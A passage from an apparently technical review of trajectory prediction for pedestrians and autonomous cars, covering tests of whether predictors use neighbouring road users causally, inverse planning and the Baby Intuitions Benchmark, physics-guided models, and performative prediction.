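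In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) used this method on several predictors. On ETH/UCY, nuScenes and drone footage from the Stanford campus, even the most helpful neighbour contributed almost nothing, no more than a random person the researchers inserted into the scene. When they cut off all input from neighbours, Trajectron++'s average error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31 on ETH/UCY and stayed at 0.49 on nuScenes.

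The result was very different for professional basketball. After training on recordings of games, the same type of network had an average error of 4.86 with the other players in its input and 6.62 without them. The design could evidently learn about interaction where interaction mattered enough. This fits the invented example quite well, where raising the share of interactions changed what was useful to learn.

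Makansi and colleagues acknowledge that a value near zero shows only that the predictor made no use of a neighbour, not that the neighbour had no influence on the person. To call such a value a failure of the predictor, we need to know from another source that the neighbour influenced the person.

The usual scores can also hide how much neighbours contribute. *TIGFlow-GRPO* (2026) tests a pedestrian predictor on ETH with and without its interaction component. Without it, the final error of the best candidate rose only modestly, but the average over all candidates rose from 2.718 to 3.103. With many candidates, one may land near the true endpoint even if the predictor can't predict what the neighbours will do. But the choice of score doesn't explain everything. Makansi and colleagues also used a measure that takes in the predicted probabilities, and Trajectron++ still did no better on nuScenes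 with neighbours than without them. In other settings, the contribution may be small. In *Multi-Person Human Motion Forecasting in Complex Scenes* (2026), social context reduced the average path error in short-term forecasts by only 3.4 millimetres.

A predictor may also respond to neighbours without having learned a dependable rule about them. Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, tested this with collision avoidance, because pedestrians very rarely walk into one another. On unaltered recordings, six predictors forecast collisions in 7% to 16% of cases. When the researchers shifted one person's observed path slightly, often by only a few centimetres, the predictors forecast collisions far more often.

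This was a search for the worst case, so it doesn't show how often ordinary measurement noise would cause such errors. In some scenes, the predictors' forecasts for other people shifted to avoid the altered path, and Saadatnejad and colleagues conclude that the models have some, though limited, social understanding.

### Deleting the road users who don't matter

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) collected independent human judgements of which road users matter, and built the CausalAgents benchmark from them. Five people watched each 20-second scene in Waymo's validation data and marked every road user who influenced the driver of the recording car. The team counted a road user as relevant if even one of the five had marked it, so that the rest would very probably be irrelevant. On average, only 13% of the road users in a scene were relevant.

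The team then deleted all the irrelevant road users and had several predictors forecast the recording car's path again. The driver would presumably have done the same thing without them, so the forecast shouldn't change. On average it hardly did. The error of one predictor, MultiPath++, rose from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But this average conceals large changes in both directions, since the error fell in 43% of scenes. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change in each scene, regardless of its sign:

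$$\mathrm{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\,\mathrm{minADE}_i^{\text{deleted}} - \mathrm{minADE}_i^{\text{original}}\,\bigr|$$

MultiPath++'s error changed by 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of its original value. The other predictors' errors changed by 25% to 35%. In most scenes the error changed little, but in some it shifted by more than a metre, and occasionally by as much as eight.

In some scenes, the forecasts broke traffic rules after the irrelevant vehicles were removed. Roelofs and colleagues think the predictors may have used those vehicles to infer where the road ran, even though the input included a detailed map. This would be a shortcut, because cars usually show where the road runs but would do so less reliably on an empty street or beside an unfamiliar kind of car park.

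Another possible, less damning explanation is that the predictors had seen few scenes as empty as those left by deleting seven-eighths of the road users. To allow for this, the team also tried deleting only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones. The average change across the predictors was then 0.051 metres, compared with 0.145 metres when the team deleted the relevant ones. So the predictors did respond more strongly to the relevant road users.

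The results also give some support to the view that broader data is enough. When Roelofs and colleagues trained one type of predictor on larger shares of the Waymo data, its forecasts became more accurate and less sensitive to the deletions. Artificially varying the training scenes also helped. For a version of MultiPath++ trained to predict every road user, randomly dropping stationary ones during training reduced the error from 0.900 to 0.819 metres and the average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres.

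Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, question whether the deletion test is fair. The labellers didn't have to trace chains of influence, so in a queue of five cars they had to mark only the car directly in front of the driver, although the first car's braking would eventually affect that driver too. Road users who are irrelevant individually can also matter together, such as two pedestrians blocking the same path. If deleting them all would have changed what the driver did, a good predictor should change its forecast when they are deleted.

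Nobody can replay a street with one pedestrian missing, but a simulator can do it easily. Rahimi and colleagues ran a crowd simulator with and without each person, and took the distance between the two resulting paths as that person's true influence on the one whose path they were predicting:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \lVert y - y_{-i} \rVert$$

They then measured how much each predictor's forecast changed when they removed the same person from its input, and compared the two effects. Six predictors were off by 0.02 to 0.05 on average for people with almost no influence, and by 0.33 to 0.72 for people with a large influence. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that predictors are already fairly robust to irrelevant individuals, and that their main weakness is underestimating real influence, especially when one person affects another through a third.

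The two ranges aren't quite comparable, because errors can be larger when the influence is large. A predictor that didn't use information about other people would be nearly perfect on irrelevant people and would miss the whole effect of the relevant ones. But that kind of predictor is the concern behind the shortcut argument. Of the six predictors, the one with the lowest displacement error (0.237) made the largest errors about influential people. The one with the most accurate estimates of influence had a displacement error of 0.307, so it would have ranked lower on a benchmark based on distance. However, the simulated people all follow a fixed rule for avoiding collisions, and real crowds are less orderly.

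### Neighbours that help and neighbours that harm

In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) again used Shapley values, to measure how each neighbour affected the forecasts of five newer predictors. This time the error $v(S)$ was the negative log-likelihood of the true path. Like the loss in Waymo's scaling study, this error is high when the predictor gave the true path a low probability. A scene with 20 neighbours has more than a million subsets, so the team used a standard approximation that adds the neighbours in random orders and averages the results. They called a neighbour a *super agent* if it improved the forecast and a *confounder* if it made the forecast worse.

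They then inserted the neighbours into each scene in order, starting with the most helpful. For QEANet, a predictor for nuScenes, the error fell as the helpful neighbours went in and then rose again with the harmful ones. The rise was much stronger on validation scenes than on training scenes, a sign that the network had fitted coincidences in its training data. The pattern held for the other predictors, though its size varied greatly (minADE in metres, lower is better):

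| Predictor | Test data | No neighbours | All neighbours | Helpful neighbours only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.116 | 1.053 | 0.961 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 1.024 | 0.948 | 0.882 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.893 | 0.700 | 0.695 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.841 | 0.673 | 0.667 |
| BeTop | Waymo, interacting pairs | 1.221 | 0.988 | 0.912 |

Jost and colleagues next tested whether QEANet's results were stable across training runs. A network starts training from random numbers, and if it learns who really influences whom, the choice of those numbers shouldn't matter much. The team trained QEANet five times on the same data and counted how many of the five networks each neighbour helped. If each neighbour had a 50% chance of helping each network, all five would agree on only about 6% of neighbours. The actual counts were close to those expected by chance. Repeating the forecasts with a single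 trained network gave consistent results, so the disagreement came from the training and not from measurement noise.

Finally, the team compared MTR's Shapley values with the human labels from CausalAgents. Road users labelled relevant were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast, and many made it worse. Those labelled irrelevant helped about as often as chance would predict. Jost and colleagues conclude that the predictors learn unstable, non-causal ways of using information about nearby road users, and that a car's behaviour may therefore depend on which training run its developers used.

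### How much the neighbour studies prove

These figures contradict the strongest version of the shortcut claim, that predictors learn nothing useful about interaction. Removing all the neighbours raised MTR's error from 0.700 to 0.893 metres, an increase of 28%. Some of the increase may be due to the removal itself, because empty streets are unusual in the training data. The increase also varied a good deal between training runs. But the effect is much larger than the near-zero contributions that Makansi and colleagues found with older networks.

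MTR's forecasts also depended more on relevant road users than on irrelevant ones. When Jost and colleagues deleted the relevant ones, MTR's error changed by an average of 61.7% per scene, compared with 12.7% when they deleted the irrelevant ones, who are far more numerous. A large change in the first case is desirable because a forecast should depend on the people who influence the driver. The second figure should ideally be zero, but it may be even higher than 12.7%, as Ahmadi and colleagues measured about 20% when they trained the same type of network.

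The researchers chose the neighbours for the "helpful only" scores by checking which ones brought the forecast closer to what really happened, which no car could do in advance. This selection would lower the error even if every neighbour were pure noise. If ten irrelevant neighbours each nudged the forecast slightly in a random direction, about half of the nudges would happen to point towards the true path, and keeping only those would improve the forecast. The gap between the last two columns of the table is therefore an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, and the real figure may be much smaller.

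The same reasoning weakens the result on stability. If roughly 87% of road users are irrelevant, as the CausalAgents labels suggest, then most neighbours have no true effect for the five networks to agree on. Whether such a neighbour slightly helps or harms the prediction would depend on chance in each run. The count also gives tiny and large effects the same weight, so the five networks could agree perfectly on the one pedestrian who matters and still look random overall.

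The weak match with the human labels is harder to explain away, because relevant road users do have an effect that a predictor could learn. A single recording can still be misleading. A pedestrian at the kerb may rightly lead a predictor to expect that a driver will yield, and if this driver happens to go first, the pedestrian will count as harmful to the forecast. The labels are also broad, and 24% of the relevant road users were marked by only one of the five labellers. Both problems would make a strong match look weaker, but they probably can't explain why so many relevant road users made forecasts worse.

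The remaining, more moderate claim is that predictors learn a mix of real and incidental influences. The mix seems to differ between predictors. In the table, using all the neighbours gave MTR and EDA about 97% of the improvement available from the helpful ones alone, while QEANet got only about 41%. The amount of data may be part of the reason, since MTR and EDA trained on a fifth of the Waymo data, which is still far more than nuScenes contains. The predictors' designs also differ, and the comparison can't separate the effect of design from that of data.

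Even a moderate amount of incidental learning could matter in unfamiliar situations. Relying on a link between parked cars and the shape of the road does little harm while the link holds, and tests on scenes from the same cities will rarely expose it. If predictors rely on such links, their errors should grow in places where the links break. Apart from the hotel experiment, though, most of this evidence comes from deleting road users in familiar cities, not from testing predictors in new ones.

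### Training predictors to be selective

Jost and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of unhelpful neighbours with an *information bottleneck*, a component that limits how much information about the neighbours can reach the rest of the network. Let $X_1$ be the neighbours' movements, $X_2$ the past movement of the road user whose path the network is predicting, $Y$ that road user's future path, and $T$ a compressed summary of the neighbours. Training minimises

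$$\mathcal{L} = -I(Y;T \mid X_2) + \beta\, I(X_1;T \mid X_2)$$

$I$ stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards the network for keeping information that helps to predict the future path beyond what the road user's own movement allows. The second penalises all the information it keeps, and $\beta$ sets how strongly.

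The bottleneck had mixed results. On the Waymo benchmark it lowered MTR's error from 0.673 to 0.664 metres and EDA's from 0.654 to 0.640. QEANet also improved slightly, but it improved by a similar amount with no neighbours in the scene, so better use of neighbours can't be the reason. LAformer and BeTop got worse. MTR became a little less sensitive to the deletion of irrelevant road users (from 12.7% to 11.6%), but also to the deletion of relevant ones (from 61.7% to 58.1%). Which road users were helpful still varied between training runs.

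Jost and colleagues accept that the bottleneck doesn't teach a predictor to tell causes from coincidences. This seems to follow from the formula. A coincidence that holds throughout the training data is as informative about the recorded future as a real influence, so training rewards the network equally for keeping either.

Ahmadi and colleagues built a more explicit filter into a predictor called CRiTIC. A separate network estimates which road users influence which others, and a penalty keeps the number of links small. During training, random noise replaces much of the information from the remaining road users. Deleting irrelevant road users changed CRiTIC's error by 9.9%, compared with 21.5% for MTR, although CRiTIC's error on the intact scenes was higher (0.389 metres against 0.339). Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that this test has a weakness, because a predictor that ignored all its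 neighbours would get a perfect score.

They also tested CRiTIC on INTERACTION, a dataset from 11 locations around the world, using different locations and driving scenarios for training and testing. In the new settings, CRiTIC's average error was 0.39 metres, slightly better than MTR's 0.42, and the two had the same error at the end of the path. They emphasise that CRiTIC's error rose less between the familiar and new settings, by 0.20 metres against MTR's 0.28. But more than half of that difference arose because CRiTIC was worse in the familiar settings, where its error was 0.19 metres against MTR's 0.14.

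Rahimi and colleagues instead taught their predictor about influence directly, training it simultaneously on real recordings and on pairs of simulated scenes with and without a particular person. An extra term in the training objective made the network's internal summary of a scene change more when the missing person had a greater true influence. In simulation, this generally reduced errors in denser crowds and in a new street layout. On ETH/UCY, the predictor outperformed the ordinary version with only a quarter of the real recordings. The gain on basketball recordings was smaller, with average error falling from 0.562 to 0.544 metres. The method assumes that real people influence one another roughly as the simulator's rules prescribe, which is more plausible for avoiding collisions than for deciding who goes first at a crossing.

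A better test than deleting irrelevant people would be to change something that should matter and check that the forecast changes correctly. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) does this for driving models that combine vision, language and action. It tests them with yes-or-no questions about an altered scene. Where the answer implies that the car should behave differently, it also measures the distance between the model's predicted path and a reference path for that scene. The reference paths are synthetic, so a model's score depends partly on whether the designers were right about how the car should respond.

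## The case for building in assumptions about goals and motion

A network trained on recordings has to learn from the data that people are trying to get somewhere and that cars can't slide sideways. If training rewards coincidences as readily as causes, developers could instead build some of these facts into the model. These assumptions would then carry over to cities missing from the recordings, provided they are true there. Researchers have mostly tested assumptions about goals in small artificial worlds, and almost all the evidence from real streets concerns assumptions about motion.

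### From actions to goals

*Inverse planning* infers a person's goal by finding which goal would make the observed actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) set out the method in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) say that such models treat other agents as rational but noisy planners.

The calculation starts with a planner. For each candidate goal $g$, the planner computes a value $Q_g(s,a)$ for every action $a$ in situation $s$. In the simplest case, this value is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the person starts with that action. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, turn the values into probabilities with a standard formula:

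$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how efficient the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the person moves at random, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always takes the shortest route. At $\beta = 0.7$, a step that makes the whole trip one unit longer is about half as likely as the best step.

Bayes' rule then turns the actions into beliefs about the goal:

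$$P(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_T) = \frac{P(g)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g')}$$

Suppose a pedestrian sets off across an open square and could be going to the bakery or the pharmacy, with equal probability. The pedestrian takes three steps, and the planner gives each of them a probability of 0.6 if the goal is the bakery and 0.3 if it is the pharmacy. The probability of the bakery is then

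$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6^3}{0.5 \times 0.6^3 + 0.5 \times 0.3^3} = \frac{0.216}{0.216 + 0.027} \approx 0.89$$

It was 0.67 after one step and 0.80 after two. To predict the fourth step, the model averages the planner's probabilities for the two goals, weighting each by that goal's current probability.

Now suppose that market stalls block the direct way to the pharmacy, and the way round them leads past the bakery. The planner recalculates the routes, and the same three steps might now have a probability of 0.6 under either goal. The model then correctly returns to 50% for each goal, without needing recordings of people walking around the stalls. A predictor that had only learned that people who set off in this direction end up at the bakery could easily stay at 89%. The planner's ability to recalculate routes is the main reason to expect inverse planning to work in unfamiliar places. Inverse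 planning does need a map that includes the stalls and a rule that people can't walk through them.

The method fails badly when the true goal is not on the list. Suppose the pedestrian is heading for a friend on a bench near the bakery. The probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1, so the model still gives the bakery 89%. If the list had included the friend, with the same prior probability as the others and a probability of 0.9 for each step, the model would have given the friend 75% and the bakery 22%.

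One safeguard is to check whether the actions are improbable under every goal on the list, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include a measure of this kind in their model. It wouldn't help here, because the pedestrian's steps fit a walk to the bakery quite well. The mistake would only show when the pedestrian stopped at the bench.

Another approach is to leave the list of candidate goals open. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) uses language to help construct a model of the agent for each situation. It cites earlier work on open-ended goal inference, which generates candidate goals from the observations and then weighs them with Bayesian filtering. This makes the list much more flexible, but the method that proposes the goals must itself generalise to unfamiliar situations.

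The planner's assumptions about people's preferences can also be wrong. In the two towns where drivers treat waiting pedestrians differently, a planner needs an estimate of how much drivers mind making someone wait, and an estimate from the first town will be wrong for the second. Inverse planning therefore handles new layouts better than new customs, unless the model can also learn people's preferences as it observes them.

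### Learning the assumptions from data

Planners take a lot of work to write, and in *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) argued that writing them by hand becomes intractable as agents and tasks grow more complex. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. The team, at DeepMind, built ToMnet, a network that learns its assumptions about agents by observing many of them.

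One part of ToMnet condenses an agent's earlier episodes into a short list of numbers that describe its character. A second part does the same for the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next. The network's weights capture what all the agents have in common and serve as its prior, while the summaries record what is particular to each agent.

In one experiment, agents moved around small grids containing four objects. Each agent had its own preferences and planned its route perfectly. When ToMnet was shown an agent making a long detour to one object, it predicted that the agent would go for the same object in a new grid. ToMnet also learned some things that hold for every agent of this type, without anyone programming them in. For example, if an agent could reach only one object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would take it, even with no earlier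 data on that agent.

However, the network was tested on agents much like those it was trained on. In a later experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 artificial agents and tested it on 120 others from the same three "species" (blind, sighted without memory, and sighted with memory), with the same range of preferences. The two groups differed only in the random numbers used to start the agents' own training. ToMnet also passed a version of a classic test in which an agent acts on a false belief because someone has moved an object unseen, but its training had included objects swapping places out of an agent's sight.

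The team did test ToMnet on a different species in the simplest experiment, where each agent chose moves at random according to its own fixed probabilities. In some species each agent nearly always made the same move, and in others each agent's moves varied more. ToMnet predicted agents from its training species better than agents from other species, and a network trained on a mixture of two species learned to predict both. This fits the view that broader training data is enough, but it doesn't show what happens with a species missing from the mixture.

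In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) thinks theory of mind could help machines predict behaviour in rare situations, but leaves open how it would do so if the machine has to learn it from observation too. Unless someone supplies the theory in advance, it also depends on the available evidence.

### A benchmark taken from infant studies

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which Gandhi and colleagues based on experiments with infants, tests learned and Bayesian models on the same new situations. In each episode, eight short animations show a simple shape moving around a grid seen from above. For example, the shape might always go to the same one of two objects. The test then shows two endings, one that fits the shape's apparent goal and one that doesn't, and a model passes if it gives the first a lower surprise score. Guessing would score 50%.

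The benchmark tests new combinations of familiar elements. Its 28,000 training episodes include shapes that cross the grid to reach a single object, and shapes that consistently choose the same one of two objects right beside them. Only in the test does a shape have to cross the grid to reach the object it prefers. The test also swaps the objects' positions to check whether the model has linked the preference to the object or to its location.

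Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks, partly modelled on ToMnet. Two predicted the shape's next action (one of them with a recurrent memory) and the third predicted the next video frame. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later tested their Bayesian model on the same tasks (accuracy in %, higher is better):

| Task | Bayesian model | Action network | Action network with memory | Video network |
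|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring an object, not a place | 99.7 | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Keeping different agents' preferences apart | 99.2 | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Preferred object out of reach | 99.7 | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Taking efficient routes | 96.0 | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
| Using a key only when necessary | 98.5 | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 |

The networks learned their training tasks well, but many of their errors came from shortcuts. The two with a recurrent memory tended to predict that the shape would go to the nearer object, regardless of which object it had chosen before. The simple action network linked the shape's preference to a location, so it scored well below chance on the first task. In the key task, the networks mostly predicted that the shape would head straight for its goal. They were right at least 99% of the time when there was no barrier, but only 47% to 63% when the outcome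 depended on whether a barrier blocked the way.

The Bayesian model used inverse planning to estimate each agent's preferences and efficiency from the eight animations. It could therefore infer that one agent preferred the blue object and that another moved inefficiently. When an object was out of reach, the model removed it from the possible goals and divided the probability among the rest.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. The Bayesian model received the exact positions of everything in the grid, while the networks had to work from images. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also wrote out the rules of the grid by hand, including how much a diagonal move counts and what keys do, and several of their assumptions match the abilities that the benchmark tests. A version that worked out the positions from three-dimensional scenes did about as well on a related test, so the exact positions probably don't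 explain most of the gap. The result shows that correct assumptions carry over very well to new combinations, but not that anyone could write equally good assumptions for a busy street. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the work gets harder as environments become more realistic and goals more complex.

Learned models have also improved. In *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) built IRENE, a network that represents the agent and the objects as a graph. It set new records on three of the five tasks, with gains of up to 48.9%. Those gains must be over earlier networks, because a model that already scores 96% or more could not be improved on by that much. IRENE was better at linking preferences to particular agents and at recognising when an obstacle mattered. This means that part of what the first networks lacked was a suitable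 way to represent the scene, not a hand-written planner.

Infants don't pass every test either. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the animations to 11-month-olds and measured how long they looked at each ending. The infants looked longer when a shape switched to a new object, and when a previously efficient shape took a needless detour. They showed no clear difference in the tasks about separate agents and unreachable objects. A near-perfect score therefore reflects the designers' idea of sensible behaviour more than what infants expect. But on the two tasks they passed, the infants needed only eight short animations, while the networks trained on thousands of episodes.

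### Smooth paths on unfamiliar roads

Predictors for real traffic rarely contain a planner for other people's goals. Their designers more often build in facts about movement, for example that paths are smooth.

In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) tested this assumption by training predictors on Argoverse 2 and testing them on Waymo data, and then the reverse. They gave both datasets the same format, with five seconds of history, 4.1 seconds to predict, and only the map features that both contain. Most predictors take in and output paths as lists of separate positions, so they can pick up measurement noise and produce forecasts that no vehicle could follow. The team's own predictor, EP, represents paths and lanes as polynomial curves, which need only a few numbers and can't jitter. EP has 345,000 parameters, compared with about 1.9 million for Forecast-MAE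 and 7.6 million for QCNet, two established predictors that use position lists.

When trained and tested on Argoverse 2, EP was the least accurate of the three models. Its most probable forecast was off by an average of 1.16 metres, against 0.90 for QCNet. On Waymo's scenes, though, the same model's error was two centimetres lower, and it generalised best of the three. Considered alone, this is good evidence that a restrictive assumption can make a model less accurate on the dataset it was trained on but help it stay accurate on others.

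The reverse test was much less encouraging. All the predictors did badly on Argoverse 2, even though Waymo supplied more than twice as many training examples (472,000 against 200,000). EP's single-forecast error rose by 78%, from 0.82 to 1.46 metres. When only the best of six forecasts counted, EP's average error rose from 0.36 to 0.61 metres and QCNet's from 0.34 to 0.70.

EP's advantage almost disappears at the end of the path. On Argoverse 2, its final error was 1.20 metres and QCNet's was 1.21. That was an increase of 49% for EP and 74% for QCNet, but EP had started from a higher error on Waymo's own scenes (0.80 metres against 0.70). QCNet was also handicapped because the team ran out of memory and had to limit it to 50 road users and 80 map elements per scene.

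Some of EP's robustness came from its training. The best version learned to make several forecasts for every road user in a scene, not only the one the benchmark scores. With this training, the best-of-six average error rose by 0.25 metres between Waymo and Argoverse 2, compared with 0.31 metres without it.

Yao and colleagues suggest two reasons why predictors trained on the larger dataset did worse. Lengthening Waymo's usual one second of history to five may have moved the difficult manoeuvre into the input and left an easier stretch to predict. Argoverse 2 is also noisier than Waymo, and predictors trained on clean data may cope poorly with noise. The team hasn't separated the two explanations. In either case, the change in the task mattered far more than whether the predictor used polynomials.

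One of the three, *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026), extends the approach to generating joint futures for all road users in a scene. Yao finds that polynomials of moderate degree match real movement closely enough not to limit accuracy. The generated scenes were also more plausible and physically consistent than those from conventional predictors. Yao warns that distance errors may not reveal such differences, since a forecast can end close to the right place after an impossible swerve.

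### Simple rules for pedestrians

*TrajEvo* provides a similar test for pedestrians, using evolved prediction rules. On the ETH/UCY recordings used to evolve the rules, their average error was 0.35 metres for the best of 20 forecasts, against 0.20 for the best network, MoFlow. The rules did better on drone footage from the Stanford campus, which was new to both the rules and the networks. Their average error was 12.6 pixels, against 14.6 for the best network, EigenTrajectory. The paper's introduction reports an improvement of over 20%, but the margin over EigenTrajectory is 13% for the average error and 7% for the final error.

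The rules contain very little about other people. In the version printed in the paper, 14 of the 20 forecasts continue the person's recent velocity with small random variations, three turn it slightly, and one slows it down. The remaining two are supposed to avoid collisions, but the repulsion in the code is so weak that no single neighbour can move a forecast by even a centimetre over 4.8 seconds. The assumption that carried over to the new place was that people mostly keep walking as they were.

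The plain constant-velocity rule had an error of 18.8 pixels, worse than EigenTrajectory's, so simplicity wasn't enough by itself. The networks had also trained only on ETH/UCY, which has about 40 minutes of footage, so a supporter of broader data could reasonably say that the comparison shows how networks behave with very little training data.

### Adding the physics of a car

Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, built in more physics and tested it in unfamiliar cities. Their predictor uses the bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one back wheel. With position $(x, y)$, heading $\theta$, speed $v$, steering angle $\delta$, acceleration $a$ and distance $L$ between the wheels, the car moves according to

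$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v\tan\delta}{L}, \qquad \dot v = a$$

In the first two equations, a car moves in the direction it is pointing. A network estimates how the heading and speed will change, and the equations turn these estimates into a path. The equations only partly constrain the final forecast, because the network can set the turning rate freely and later layers combine the path with information about the scene to produce a forecast that doesn't have to satisfy the equations exactly.

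The predictor is also meant to separate features that all cities share from those peculiar to one. During training, the program replaces half of the numbers that describe the map with random noise and penalises the network if its forecast changes. This should make the network encode the information its forecast depends on in the other half. The procedure doesn't compare different cities, so the network keeps the features that were useful in training, which may not hold everywhere.

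Zong and colleagues ran two tests without any further training on the new data. They first trained on Pittsburgh scenes from nuPlan and tested on nuScenes, which comes from Boston and Singapore. They then trained on a tenth of the Waymo data and tested on nuPlan. The table shows the results for their predictor and three standard ones, including Wayformer, a transformer network (Brier-minFDE, lower is better):

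| Predictor | Pittsburgh to nuScenes | Waymo to nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-guided model | 2.86 | 2.56 |
| Wayformer | 3.30 | 2.64 |
| AutoBot | 3.43 | 2.93 |
| MTR | 3.88 | 2.62 |

The physics-guided model was best in both tests, but its lead over the next best fell from 0.44 to 0.06. Zong and colleagues observe that Wayformer and MTR transferred well from Waymo, and suggest that with enough data such networks learn relationships that generalise. But the amount of data may not be the main reason. A tenth of the Waymo data is about 49,000 scenes, only moderately more than the 35,000 from Pittsburgh, but the Waymo scenes come from six cities and include more turns. The test sets also differ, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that built-in physics helps most when the training data are narrow, and that more varied data can provide much of the same benefit.

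The team also repeated the first test with parts of the model removed. In this experiment, the error was 2.65 for the full model, 3.20 without the bicycle model, 3.31 without the separation of map features, and 4.57 without either. The network without either component was far worse than Wayformer, and adding just one brought it only to about Wayformer's level. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making up for a weak base network, and adding the same components to Wayformer would be a better test.

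A poor built-in assumption can make forecasts worse. Zong and colleagues also tested APE, which switches between a trained network and a constant-velocity rule, and it came last in both tests, with errors of 9.21 and 8.37. They point out that the rule can't predict turns, so when the network fails at an unfamiliar junction, APE has to choose between two bad forecasts. The size of the gap is misleading, though, because the other methods could submit six forecasts and APE seems to have relied on one. Its error was the same with and without the probability penalty, which implies that it assigned all its probability to a single forecast.

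### Possible movements and likely choices

These driving and pedestrian studies support inverse planning only indirectly. They show that some hand-written assumptions still work in a new city, but these assumptions are about the shape of a path and the mechanics of a car. None of the successful predictors infers a person's goal by comparing how well different possible goals explain what the person has done.

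For the driver and the pedestrian at the kerb, stopping at the line and driving through are both smooth motions that the bicycle model allows. Physics can rule out a forecast in which the car jumps sideways onto the pavement, but it doesn't make yielding more or less likely than going first. Zong and colleagues do show scenes where their model predicts that a vehicle will stop for a pedestrian and rival models do not. The bicycle equations don't include pedestrians, so any success in those forecasts comes from the learned parts of the model.

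The evidence for assumptions about goals is stronger in one respect, because the Baby Intuitions Benchmark tests whether a model has inferred what an agent wants. But its agents move alone through a grid whose rules the modeller fully knows. A direct test on the road would change something that alters people's plans, such as by closing a crossing, and compare how well an inverse planner and a well-trained network predict where each person goes in the same real scenes.

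## The case that prediction cannot be separated from interaction

On a real street, a self-driving car changes the plans of the people it is predicting. The car's planner, the program that chooses its path, relies on the predictor, so a new predictor can change how the car moves and how people respond to it. On this view, testing a predictor on recordings made beforehand is not enough, and developers have to test it as part of a system that acts among people who respond to it.

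### How a predictor changes its own data

Suppose parked vehicles on a street leave room for only one car at a time. When two human drivers meet there, the oncoming driver goes first 40% of the time. A driverless car then starts using the street and, out of caution, always waits. Local drivers who used to yield learn that they needn't, and after a few weeks 90% of them go first. The car's predictor still predicts 40%, because it was trained on recordings made before the car arrived. If the developers retrain it on new recordings, it will correctly predict 90%, and waiting will seem justified. But the car never goes first in the new recordings, so the developers can't use them to estimate how many drivers would still yield if it did.

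Machine-learning researchers call this *performative prediction*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the theory, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that arises once that model is in use. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

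$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

Because $\theta$ appears twice, the risk can be lowered either by *learning*, which means fitting existing behaviour better, or by *steering*, which means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Ordinary training treats the distribution as fixed, so it allows only for learning. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the usual remedy, retraining, as a loop in which developers fit the model to current data, deploying it shifts the data, and the model is out of date again.

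A small calculation shows where the loop can lead. Let $\theta$ now be the probability that the predictor gives to the oncoming driver going first. Suppose the car waits more often when $\theta$ is higher, and that drivers respond so that the share who really go first is

$$R(\theta) = 0.3 + 0.6\,\theta$$

The predictor starts at 0.40, and the true share becomes 0.54. Retraining moves the prediction to 0.54, which raises the share to 0.62. Further retraining raises the share to 0.67 and eventually to 0.75, where prediction and behaviour agree. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a point performatively stable and compare it to an echo chamber, since the data collected there never contradict the model.

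They also show that retraining settles down if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to the model, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data. With squared error in the street example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.6 and $\gamma/\beta$ is 1, so each round of retraining removes 40% of the remaining distance to the point where the model settles. The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks don't have, so it doesn't guarantee that retraining a real trajectory predictor would settle down.

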